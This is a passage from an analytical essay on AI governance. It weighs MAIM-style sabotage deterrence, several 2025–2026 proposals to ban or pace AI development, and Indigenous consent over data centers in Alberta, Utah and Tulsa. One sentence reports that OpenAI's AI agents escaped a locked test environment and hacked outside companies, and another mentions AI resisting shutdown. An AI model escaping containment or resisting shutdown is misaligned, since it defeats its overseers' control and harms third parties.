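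Hendrycks and Khoja reject comparisons of this kind because MAIM works by stopping the project in advance, with no need for retaliation. But by the same formula, deterrence is weaker without retaliation. If a failed attempt to build superintelligence loses only the money spent on it, *D* is zero and the threshold falls from 910 to 10. If world dominance were worth 1,000 times the cost of the project, a government that cared only about the average result would try unless sabotage had a better than 99.9 percent chance of stopping it. Real leaders are often more cautious than that, as Abecassis acknowledges, and a cautious government might be deterred even if sabotage were much less likely to succeed.

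Sabotage probably isn't very reliable, because developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to a saved copy. Even the Stuxnet worm probably damaged only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit. In war games Abecassis had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both down but stopped neither. A state that wanted to guarantee that a rival's project failed would have to threaten much more than the project itself, and those are the threats most likely to start a war.

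In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja make a weaker claim for the policy. They argue that even if a rival goes ahead, it has to spend money protecting its project, and it reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), likewise expect deterrence to slow AI down rather than stop it for good. A delay could be valuable if people used it to make AI safer, but MAIM doesn't ensure that they would.

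### The risk of escalation

Delaney estimates the probability of the main forecast, with China as the attacking state. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that it will set American AI back by at least six months and, if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent.

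The same estimates give a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. If one in ten of those confrontations became a nuclear war that killed 5 billion people, the added risk of nuclear war would be 1.7 percentage points. Sabotage would then have to lower the risk of extinction by about one percentage point to save more lives than it took, by the break-even calculation applied to the TIME op-ed. Some of the nuclear risk would exist even if no state adopted MAIM as a policy, so this calculation overstates the deaths the policy would cause.

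MAIM's stability depends partly on whether states can sabotage a project without bombing it. Delaney suggests that people who favor MAIM should want AI developers to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing and hack them if necessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call it dangerously unstable for projects to be so well protected that only missiles can stop them. But few governments will want to leave their most valuable technology open to attack. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States deter theft and sabotage of its AI by committing to responses such as sanctions. That policy is hard to combine with accepting that rivals may sabotage US AI.

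Researchers at RAND have proposed other ways to promote stability. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is committed to racing to superintelligence yet, and want the United States to avoid provoking it. If they are right, threats of sabotage meant to prevent a race could help start one.

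Delaney doubted that China would strike civilian AI projects, partly because of the norm against doing so. That norm has weakened since Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, which The Intercept (2026) describes as the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history. The attacks did not test MAIM, because Iran was retaliating in a war rather than trying to stop a superintelligence. But they did show that striking a shared facility can harm civilians. Fortune (2026) reports that the strikes disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain site was targeted for its role in supporting the enemy's military, but it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected American military computing. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that the attacks did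 not end the Gulf's AI ambitions.

### Who lives far from population centers

To keep MAIM stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend, among other measures, "placement of AI infrastructure far from population centers," so that a strike on a data center should spare cities. Delaney also recommends remote sites, so that rivals can sabotage them "with less loss of life and lower escalation risk." Neither recommendation specifies whose land would be used, mentions the people who live there, or proposes using Indigenous land.

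The rest is a modest inference. Land far from a city is usually somebody's home. During the Cold War, the United States put many of its nuclear missiles in thinly populated parts of the Great Plains, and some of the silos are on the Fort Berthold Reservation in North Dakota, home of the Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara Nation. An attack on the missiles would also have hit the people living around them. A search for remote data center sites could easily lead to similar places, and developers have already proposed projects on Indigenous land for other reasons.

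The advice to build data centers away from cities would probably save lives overall. Suppose a strike on a data center would kill 1,000 people in a city but only 10 in a remote area. If the remote site is also easier to attack without starting a war, the chance of a strike might rise from 1 to 5 percent. Expected deaths would still fall from 10 to 0.5. But the advice makes the standoff safer partly by making the data center a more acceptable target, and the ten people near the remote site, who were in no danger before, now have a 5 percent chance of dying.

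Of the proposals examined so far, this comes closest to the sacrifices Whyte describes. A small group would bear a danger so that a larger one could be safer, and the people recommending it don't discuss the small group's consent. But it differs greatly from Celilo Falls, where the dam was certain to destroy the fishery. A data center might never come under attack, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are trying to reduce the number of deaths. Putting the data centers in cities, where many Indigenous people also live, would not be better.

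Under MAIM, a few powerful states would make decisions for everyone else without asking for their consent. The spying and hacking would also outlast the emergency. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves observe that intelligence agencies and military hackers prepare to disrupt rivals' technology even when little is at stake.

Remote siting is easier to fix than the rest of the regime. Governments could require a developer to get the consent of people living nearby. For that consent to be informed, the developer would have to tell them that it preferred their land partly because an attack there would kill fewer people.

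## Bans and slowdowns sought through public consent

MAIM would leave the decision to a few governments and their spies. Other people who want to stop or slow AI have taken their case to voters and legislators, which gives everyone else some chance to argue back. Four such proposals came out between October 2025 and November 2026, with very different terms.

| Proposal | What it would stop | For how long | Who would decide | Penalty |
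|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Left open | None stated |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | Nothing yet | Left open | The US government would support an international effort to build the tools | None in the request |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | Permanently for superintelligence; for the rest, until a regulator has set rules | Congress and a new federal agency | Up to 20 years in prison; the "corporate death penalty" for companies |
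| Dario Amodei's plan (November 2026) | Use of a much stronger model to improve the next one; training and releases that pose too great a risk | 60 to 90 days at first for the former; until safeguards catch up for the latter | Congress and a qualified agency | The government could block training or release, and companies could still face lawsuits |

### A statement and a letter

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute released the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. A signatory writing in Asia Times stressed that the statement called for a global ban, unlike the 2023 open letter, which asked for a temporary pause.

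More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, and religious leaders, had signed the statement by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, so the signatories don't share a political program.

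Under the statement, the ban stays in place if scientists disagree or the public is unconvinced, so people who want to build superintelligence have to persuade both first. This is close in spirit to free, prior and informed consent. But the statement doesn't specify how strong the support must be, who would measure it, or which public it means.

Employees of the leading AI companies asked for much less in "Pacing the Frontier," published on July 28, 2026. They want the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The statement came a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two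 outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees were asking governments to prepare a way of slowing AI development, not to slow it now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, likewise describes tools for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. The request doesn't specify who would decide that a slowdown was necessary.

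Preparing early is a good answer to Whyte's worry that people in a hurry fall back on familiar moves. Leicht (2026) has a similar worry about AI. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht thinks governments will probably try to slow AI at some point, nobody yet knows what "pacing" means in practice, and without preparation policymakers will rush into a flawed version. If Leicht is right, the time to consult people about the tools is while experts are still designing them.

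### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced their bill on September 3, 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor the most advanced systems and supervise both the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty," a term that usually means forced dissolution.

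The ban may reach much further than its name suggests. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most writers on the subject use the term for AI that is far better than people at everything. AI models have already solved famous open problems in mathematics and write most of the code at the leading labs, so a court could plausibly find some models on sale today illegal under the sponsors' definition. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is much closer to the danger that worries the bill's supporters.

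Sanders wanted to restrain the industry before the July break-in. The U.S. Senate (2026) record shows that in March he introduced a moratorium on building new data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that he and Bannon had joined in opposing data centers. He would probably still want limits on AI companies if the fear of superintelligence passed. As with the dam at Celilo, we can ask who wanted the measure before the emergency, and here it was a long-standing opponent of the companies the bill would restrain. His earlier opposition is a good reason to check the claims about danger carefully, but it's hard to call the bill a cover for the powerful.

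The sponsors are less careful about harm. Their announcement describes what AI might do to people if nobody stops it, but not what people might lose during a pause. A new agency could easily take years to write its rules, and that delay could harm someone waiting for a medicine that AI might help discover.

### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September 2026, Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He still concludes that companies must improve their models more slowly, so that work on the risks can keep up.

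In November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are large, and he believes it can be safe. The law would require frontier companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or outside testers they license, would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter series, compares these evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, a precedent that regulators know well.

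The newest part would limit how quickly companies could use AI to improve AI. When a company finished a model much more capable than its last one, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to make future models more capable. An agency could lengthen the wait. The government could also block a training run or a release that posed an unacceptable risk, but it would have to follow a defined administrative process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

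Anthropic has begun a 14-day version of the wait. According to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), the company has also postponed the first large stage of training for its next models by at least six weeks and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates that these measures would cause only short delays. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's postponed training run alone delays dangerous abilities by only two or three days. Lifland warns that these figures are very uncertain, but even a five-month delay would last only about a fifth of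 the 24 months between US House elections. A slowdown of that length might help engineers and regulators, but most voters would get no chance to judge the result before the next stage began.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he wants an immediate pause followed by hard negotiation with Beijing. Amodei thinks good choices by builders and governments can make the risks very small without a halt. Most of their disagreement comes from these different views of what it would take to reduce the risk. Public consent can settle who should bear the risk of being wrong, but not which view is right.

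### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei's November plan was an example of this, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). The new push for reform began after a researcher resigned from Anthropic. In September, Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks had suggested the resignation was "orchestrated." The complaint also comes from the left. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) supports regulation and thinks Trump is foolish to say none is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

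Whyte would recognize Sacks's suspicion that powerful people are exploiting an emergency. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks called the fear "a panic" and left safety to the developers. That is a strange conclusion if the worry is that a few companies will end up in charge, because it leaves safety to those same companies.

Several parts of Amodei's plan are hard to explain as self-interest. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they wouldn't burden a small startup. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

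There is also a case for the charge. A newcomer that reached the frontier would need to pay for the same testing and evaluators as Anthropic, which can afford them much more easily. The plan also lets today's leaders keep building and tightens export controls against their Chinese rivals. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei published the plan. Investors don't seem to have expected it to cost the company much, although one morning's share price is weak evidence. The charge seems wrong about the plan as a whole but reasonable about who sets the thresholds. If the only people who understand a danger work for the companies, their judgment will decide what counts as safe, even when the agency is formally independent.

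OpenAI's own proposal is easier to criticize. Parekh observes that when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on AI the same day, they specified no government role, waiting period or enforcement. Their proposal would leave the public with only the companies' promises to consent to.

### What the public has supported

Some polling suggests that most Americans want AI companies to slow down. A commenter on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a copy of the statement, quoted figures from a survey that the Future of Life Institute published around the same time. In that survey, only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development, and 64 percent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or at all.

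The institute's poll deserves some caution because the institute was campaigning for a ban. The poll also predates the events of 2026. More importantly, the people who agreed that superhuman AI should wait didn't say how long they would wait, what they would give up, or whether they want to send engineers to prison. Someone in the 64 percent could still be very surprised to learn that Sanders and Casar's definition might cover the chatbot they use at work.

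Elections are a more demanding test of public consent than polls, because candidates have to defend a program and then answer for it. Parekh reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and that governors who had campaigned for tougher data center rules won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. That suggests many voters want limits, though a vote for stricter data center rules may have little to do with superintelligence.

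The past few months have partly tested Critch's idea that AI companies could convince skeptical outsiders, who would then help regulate the technology. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) found in September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act on the companies' warnings. Amodei notes that by November the White House had arranged an AI incident hotline with China and produced an accord that encourages companies to admit outside evaluators. Both are real steps, but neither lets the public refuse.

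### A majority and a people

The Dalles Dam also went through ordinary politics, and an elected Congress authorized it over the tribes' objections. The way the government decided to flood Celilo Falls was still wrong, so approval by a national majority's representatives is not enough to justify how a decision is made.

Free, prior and informed consent is meant for this situation. Article 19 of the UN declaration asks governments to seek it, through an Indigenous people's "own representative institutions," before adopting laws that may affect that people. An opinion poll can't provide that consent. In the 2020 census, about 3 percent of Americans identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with another race. A national poll of 2,000 people would reach about 60 of them, and the United States recognizes more than 570 tribes, so more than 500 tribes would have nobody in the sample.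 A petition can't provide it either. Indigenous people may have signed the statement, but anyone who signs does so as an individual and can't give their nation's consent.

Sanders and Casar don't mention tribes or Indigenous peoples in their announcement or summary, though they may have talked to tribal governments. Their proposed advisory board would consist of experts giving scientific and technical advice, with no seats reserved for the people affected by that advice. Amodei says a federal law should leave room for stricter rules, but in that passage he names only the states as governments. Tribes also make law for their own land, and they would need the same freedom written into the law.

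One could object that tribes have no special claim to be consulted on a superintelligence ban because it affects everybody alike. James Anaya, a former UN special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, argued in 2009 that the duty to consult applies when a decision may affect Indigenous peoples in ways it doesn't affect others in society. On that view, the ban itself might not trigger the duty, but sending federal inspectors onto a reservation or closing a tribe-owned business probably would.

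Asking for every people's consent raises a harder problem. Suppose each of 570 tribes, deciding independently, has a 99 percent chance of agreeing to something. The chance that all of them agree is

0.99^570 ≈ 0.003

or about 1 in 300. If building superintelligence needed everyone's consent, the ban would in practice be permanent. If the ban needed everyone's consent, it would almost certainly never start. Adding the world's other peoples makes both results more extreme, so a great deal depends on which of the two counts as the project.

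I think the consent requirement applies to building AI. Free, prior and informed consent protects people from what others want to do to them, so it lets them refuse a project but not force someone else to carry one out. A patient who hopes for a cure has a serious interest in AI progress, but a company that decides not to train a model hasn't taken the patient's land or flooded their village. The statement therefore fits the consent standard better than the other three proposals do. It is also the only one that would make public support a condition for going ahead. The bill's pause ends when the agency has its rules in place, and Amodei's plan lets companies keep building unless an agency finds the risk unacceptable.

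This argument covers the decision to refrain but not the means of enforcing it on others. Sanders said that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future," yet the bill would make it US policy to use tools such as export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere. Export controls are milder than the missile strikes that MIRI's draft treaty would allow as a last resort, but American voters would still be deciding for people in the countries cut off from American chips, who can't vote for Congress.

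These proposals use urgency in nearly the opposite way from the dam's supporters. Herbert West told Congress that a dangerous time required it to build the dam, while the statement's signatories say the danger requires companies to stop until more people have agreed. Seeking wider agreement is a good answer to the charge that a crisis is silencing debate, but it doesn't settle who takes part. A national majority that can outvote a tribe on a dam can also outvote it on AI, unless the law gives the tribe a say of its own.

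## Data centers on Indigenous land and the tribal bans

Building AI also does harm, and Indigenous peoples already bear some of it. The largest models train and run in hyperscale data centers, each of which can draw 100 megawatts or more. About 100,000 households use that much electricity. Mongabay cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that data centers in the United States directly consumed about 66 billion liters of water in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed another 800 billion. Anyone who objects that a halt would bind Indigenous peoples without their consent should also ask whether those peoples consented to the data centers.

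### Wonder Valley and the Smoky River

Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation has about 4,000 members and reserve land near Valleyview, in northwestern Alberta. Its members hunt, trap and fish well beyond the reserve under Treaty 8, which dates from 1899. In December 2024 the Alberta government, a rural municipality called Greenview and the investor Kevin O'Leary announced Wonder Valley, a $70 billion AI data center campus on former public land in Treaty 8 territory. It would run mainly on natural gas and have a capacity of 7.5 gigawatts, although MacPherson (2026), in *O’Leary Data Centre Megaproject Faces Two New Applications for Judicial Reviews*, gives nine. Even 7.5 gigawatts would supply about 7.5 million households, several times the number in Alberta.

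The finished campus would need 24 million cubic meters of water a year from the Smoky River, according to Appel's *O’Leary data centre faces setback in court*. That is more than a third of what all U.S. data centers directly consumed in 2023, though some of the water might return to the river. Alberta has licensed six million cubic meters so far.

Canadian governments have a constitutional duty to consult Indigenous peoples before making decisions that might harm their rights, although this duty usually doesn't give them a veto. Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation argues that Alberta breached this duty. The table draws on the Alberta Environmental Appeals Board's 2026 ruling in *Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation v Designated Director under the Water Act*, which includes the nation's own account, and on the court history in Mach (2026), *First Nation’s lawsuit challenging license to divert water to Kevin O’Leary’s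 data center can proceed*.

| Date | Step | What happened to the nation's concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | Alberta consults on selling the land to Greenview | The nation raises 57 concerns about water, and officials tell it to wait for specific projects |
| February 2024 | Alberta grants a preliminary certificate for 24 million cubic meters | Alberta had concluded that Greenview must consult the nation, but Greenview did not contact it |
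| November 2024 | Greenview prepares a smaller application, for six million | Alberta decides within a week that no consultation is necessary |
| April 2025 | Alberta issues the smaller license | The nation receives a copy two days later |
| April 2026 | The Appeals Board dismisses the nation's appeal | The Board finds no evidence of direct harm, and notes that it generally can't rule on the duty to consult |

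Alberta will cancel the smaller license, which is temporary, if it grants a license for the full amount. The developer can therefore start with an amount of water that Alberta considers too small to require consultation.

The nation also had trouble finding out about the plans. In January 2025 its chief, Sheldon Sunshine, met a representative of O'Leary's company. By Sunshine's account, the representative said there was "no project," although its backers had announced it the month before. On February 14, a provincial minister told the nation that nobody had submitted a new water application. Greenview had submitted one four days earlier, according to the court record described in Walker (2026), *O’Leary Digital appeal adds new front to Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation’s water license challenge*.

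Alberta has a reasonable case that this license will do little harm. It allows Greenview to take about 0.056 percent of the river's annual flow and requires it to take less when the river is low. The floating pump would operate only between mid-April and mid-November, 63 km from the nation's reserves. Even the full 24 million cubic meters would be about 0.2 percent of the annual flow.

The Alberta Environmental Appeals Board accepted that members drink from the river and hunt, fish and gather near the pump. But it dismissed the appeal because the nation had offered no evidence that the license would harm them, despite having more than seven months to collect some. The nation replied that it would have visited the site, interviewed elders and hired experts if Alberta had consulted it. It could have done some of this in seven months. But consultation is partly how a community learns whether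 a project will hurt it, so it seems backward to demand proof of harm before the community gets a hearing.

The water license also covers only a small part of the nation's concerns. Nearly all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat, and Sunshine fears the campus will warm the area and make droughts worse. A wildfire destroyed several of the nation's buildings in 2023 and left it with a $19 million deficit. In July 2025, three months after getting the license, Greenview declared an agricultural disaster. An environmental impact assessment could have examined the water, heat and power plants together, but Alberta decided Wonder Valley didn't need one.

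Weisberg (2026) reports in *Kevin O'Leary-backed data centre campus facing 3 judicial reviews by First Nation* that the nation now has three cases before the courts. It filed the water case in October 2025, and a hearing was due in December 2026. In September it challenged the decision to skip the assessment as "irrational." In October it challenged Alberta's decision to consult at the "lowest possible level," which gave the nation 15 working days to respond to the project plans.

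O'Leary's company tried to get the water case dismissed, arguing that the nation had never served it with the lawsuit. A judge refused in August. The company had based its claim to the water on a 59-page agreement but let the court read only five pages, and the judge noted that the nation hadn't known the company existed when the nation filed its case. The company has appealed. It told reporters that it has consulted in good faith since the start, and EnergyNow (2026) reports that the company hoped to begin construction in 2027 if it could get the permits and investment.

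Sunshine does not oppose industry, but he told Appel that he wants companies to provide the information in advance so that the nation's leaders can "use our own judgment to agree with them or not." This is close to a definition of free, prior and informed consent.

### The race with China and the energy emergency

O'Leary is also backing a data center campus in Box Elder County, Utah, where he openly argued from urgency. The $100 billion project would cover 40,000 acres and use more than twice the electricity the whole state uses now. Residents worried about heat, emissions and the shrinking Great Salt Lake. *Shark Tank's Kevin O'Leary wants to build a massive $100 billion data center* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the county meeting in May where a commissioner told the crowd to "grow up." The commissioners then moved to a private room and approved the project unanimously while the crowd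 watched on a livestream. Some residents applied for a referendum, which would need more than 5,000 signatures.

O'Leary said the project would help the United States beat China in AI. On Fox News, he asked which adversary would want to stop Americans from developing it and answered, "There's only one: it's China." This argument treats a local worry about water as a sign of foreign influence, so no one has to answer it. Herbert West had similarly used the struggle with communism to argue for the dam at Celilo. The promise of thousands of jobs probably mattered to the commissioners too, so it is hard to know how much the talk of China affected their vote.

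President Trump declared a national energy emergency in January 2025, partly because of the power that new technology would need. That April, the Interior Department used the declaration to shorten environmental reviews for many energy and mining projects. Reviews that could take two years would now take about 28 days at most, and tribes would have seven days to comment on damage to historic places. The procedures applied to mines, wells, pipelines and power plants rather than data centers, but a gas field that powers a data center can also destroy a tribe's sacred site.

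Alberta has appealed to ambition rather than to an emergency. The Environmental Law Centre's *Early indications are that environmental assessments are not being required* describes the province's goal of becoming the North American leader in AI data centers and its "concierge" program to help developers with their projects. The Government of Alberta says that data centers are not on its list of projects that must have an impact assessment, and that the power plants and water systems they use rely on established, well-understood technology. According to Connect CRE, a provincial spokesman has denied that Alberta let any data center skip such an assessment. The denial may be narrowly accurate, because no law required an assessment, but officials could have ordered one for Wonder Valley and chose not to.

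### Whether the case for building fits Whyte's pattern

O'Leary's argument in Utah fits the pattern fairly well, because he used a threat from abroad to dismiss the people who live near the site. The US energy emergency also fits, since the government used it to give tribes less time to object.

Alberta is a harder case for Whyte's pattern because its officials argued that data centers are made of familiar parts and need no special study, which is nearly the opposite of claiming they are unprecedented. Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation still ended up with a license it had no chance to discuss. A government can therefore bypass an Indigenous people through routine paperwork, without anyone feeling there is a crisis. Whyte's pattern describes one way of excusing harm, and someone who looked only for talk of emergencies would miss what happened in Alberta.

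The deadlines in Alberta were also tighter for the nation than for provincial officials. The nation had 15 working days to respond to the project plans. In May 2025, the Appeals Board asked provincial officials for their records on the water license. The officials promised them for July, then declined to provide them, and handed over a limited set in January 2026 after the Board ordered it. That eight-month delay weakens any argument that the project was too urgent to give the nation more than three weeks.

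The history of the site raises a similar doubt. Alberta announced in February 2020 that it would sell up to 7,000 acres there for industry, nearly five years before the Wonder Valley announcement. The AI boom gave the province and Greenview a new use for land they already wanted to develop, much as the Cold War gave the dam's supporters a new argument for a site engineers had chosen long before.

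The race with China may be real, but it is a weak excuse for skipping consultation in this case. The earliest start date for construction at Wonder Valley is more than two years after the project was announced, which left plenty of time to share the plans and study the river. MIRI's proposed treaty would burden the world far more, but its timetable leaves more room for objections than Alberta gave the nation.

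### Tulsa and the Cherokee Nation's ban

Most of Tulsa, Oklahoma, lies inside the Muscogee and Cherokee reservations, but the city government decides what most companies can build there. Meta's data center project in east Tulsa would cost more than $1 billion, and residents disagree about it. Cheyenna Morgan, an enrolled member of the Keetoowah Band of Cherokee, coordinates Stop Data Colonialism, a coalition against hyperscale data centers. Morgan told Mongabay that electricity bills in the community had already gone up and that people expected more increases. In March 2026 the city council paused data center construction to allow time to study the project's effects.

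The council imposed the pause and could lift it without asking any tribe. This arrangement goes back to around 1900, when Congress divided the communal lands of the Cherokee and Muscogee nations into individual plots. Outsiders soon acquired much of that land. The Cherokee reservation still covers nearly 7,000 square miles, but the Cherokee Nation directly controls only a small part of it.

In August 2026 the Cherokee Nation banned hyperscale data centers on its lands. TechRadar's *Cherokee Nation joins list of tribes banning data centers on tribal lands* reports that a task force led by the principal chief, Chuck Hoskin Jr., polled citizens and found that 64 percent of 1,593 respondents opposed data center campuses on Cherokee lands. The task force's 37-page report dealt mainly with water, air quality, noise and the protection of cultural resources.

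The Nation set a different rule for land inside the reservation that it doesn't control. Developers there must consult it early or go without its support. This gives companies a reason to consult, but one that has its permits and doesn't need the Nation's support could probably build anyway. According to TechRadar, every hyperscale project in Oklahoma is on non-tribal land. One of them is Google's campus at Pryor, which is inside the Cherokee reservation, has operated since 2011 and is now expanding.

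If the task force chose its respondents at random, the margin of error would be only about 2.4 percentage points. If people volunteered to respond, the result could be further off, because those who are angry about data centers are more likely to answer. But the ban doesn't depend on the poll alone. The Nation's government, which citizens elect and can vote out, was deciding about the Nation's own land. No outside government had to ask for the citizens' consent, because their own institutions made the decision.

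Other tribes have imposed similar bans or pauses, including the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma, the Kickapoo Tribe, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians and the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians. Turtle Talk's *Data Centers in Indian Country* (2026) explains that some tribes paused data centers to allow time for further studies and policy writing, so these pauses could end once that work is done. It is less clear what would end the Cherokee ban, because TechRadar calls it both a ban and a moratorium, which would normally be temporary, and mentions no end date or condition for lifting it.

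The bans are good evidence that seeking consent doesn't always slow firm action. The Cherokee Nation could ask its citizens, publish its reasons and stop the projects on its own land without waiting for another government to agree. Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, which has no such power over the Wonder Valley site, waited 14 months after filing its lawsuit for a date to argue that Alberta should have consulted it.

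The Cherokee Nation's decision also did much less harm than the emergency measures in Whyte's cases. It threatened nobody with force and took nobody's home. Some Cherokee citizens may lose a chance at a job or some community income, but they share a government with the people who wanted the ban and can try to get it reversed.

### Nations that want data centers

Some Indigenous nations see data centers as a good opportunity. The Woodland Cree First Nation, also in Alberta, recently announced plans for a 650-megawatt data center that would be powered by an idle power plant. The nation has a 51 percent stake in the project. Brooks Arcand-Paul, a member of Alberta's legislature, saw room for Indigenous collaboration on data centers and said that his own nation, Alexander First Nation, had considered the idea before O'Leary proposed his campus, according to The Tyee's *AI Plans Face Indigenous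 Opposition* (2025).

The Woodland Cree have also welcomed one project and fought another. In an earlier case, the Appeals Board let them challenge a peat company that wanted to drain more than 230 hectares of wetland, in an area where their members would have lost the use of the land and water for at least 50 years. They judged each project by what it would do to them and what they would get from it, so neither decision shows that they support or oppose industry in general.

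Owning most of a project gives the Woodland Cree a share of the profits and a strong say in how it runs, but it doesn't mean that other people nearby have agreed to it. The Woodland Cree data center, like Wonder Valley, is going ahead without a formal impact assessment, so another community that depends on the same water or air might have the same complaint as Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation.

Someone might also doubt whether a poor community is free to refuse a large investment. Whyte's criticism of John Collier's reforms, which tied tribes to extractive industries, raises a related worry. But it would be patronizing to assume that accepting is always a mistake and refusing is always wise. A better response is to make sure nations have good information and other ways to earn money before they decide. Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori-led organization in New Zealand, has written guides for tribal leaders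 on the effects of hyperscale data centers and what to consider before signing an agreement. Leaders from 85 tribal nations meet every three months to keep the organization's work in line with their communities' priorities.

Ironcloud (2026), in *The Data Center Debate Taking Over Native American Tribes*, writes that Native candidates are also "far from unified" on AI infrastructure. Meanwhile, crews were at work in August 2026 on Project Jupiter, an Oracle data center complex in Santa Teresa, New Mexico.

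### The UN discussion in July 2026

The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the UN Human Rights Council, discussed AI at a meeting in July 2026. Mongabay reports that Indigenous leaders, government representatives and experts there called for data center projects to respect free, prior and informed consent. Aluki Kotierk, an Inuk from Canada who chairs the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, said that the energy, water and minerals for data centers often come from Indigenous peoples' lands without their "meaningful participation or consent." Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway said that large data centers were already putting pressure on Sámi territory, and that the Sámi needed to take part in discussions about limits.

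Delegates thought that stopping companies from collecting Indigenous knowledge for AI without consent was just as important as protecting land and water. Greenland has no data centers yet, but Julia Aka Wille, an Inuk from there, feared that the energy they use elsewhere would add to the warming that is melting Arctic ice. Aka Wille also hoped that AI could help teach and preserve Indigenous languages. Most participants whose views were reported wanted a say in how companies build and use AI rather than an end to it.

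Rochelle Diver, a citizen of the Fond du Lac Band of Lake Superior Ojibwe who works for the International Indian Treaty Council, wanted a moratorium on data centers. Indigenous people also argue from urgency, as Diver did when she told the meeting, "We are in an urgent situation." But whether a measure gives communities more time to decide matters more than whether someone uses the word "urgent." The moratorium would give them more time, whereas the energy emergency gave tribes less.

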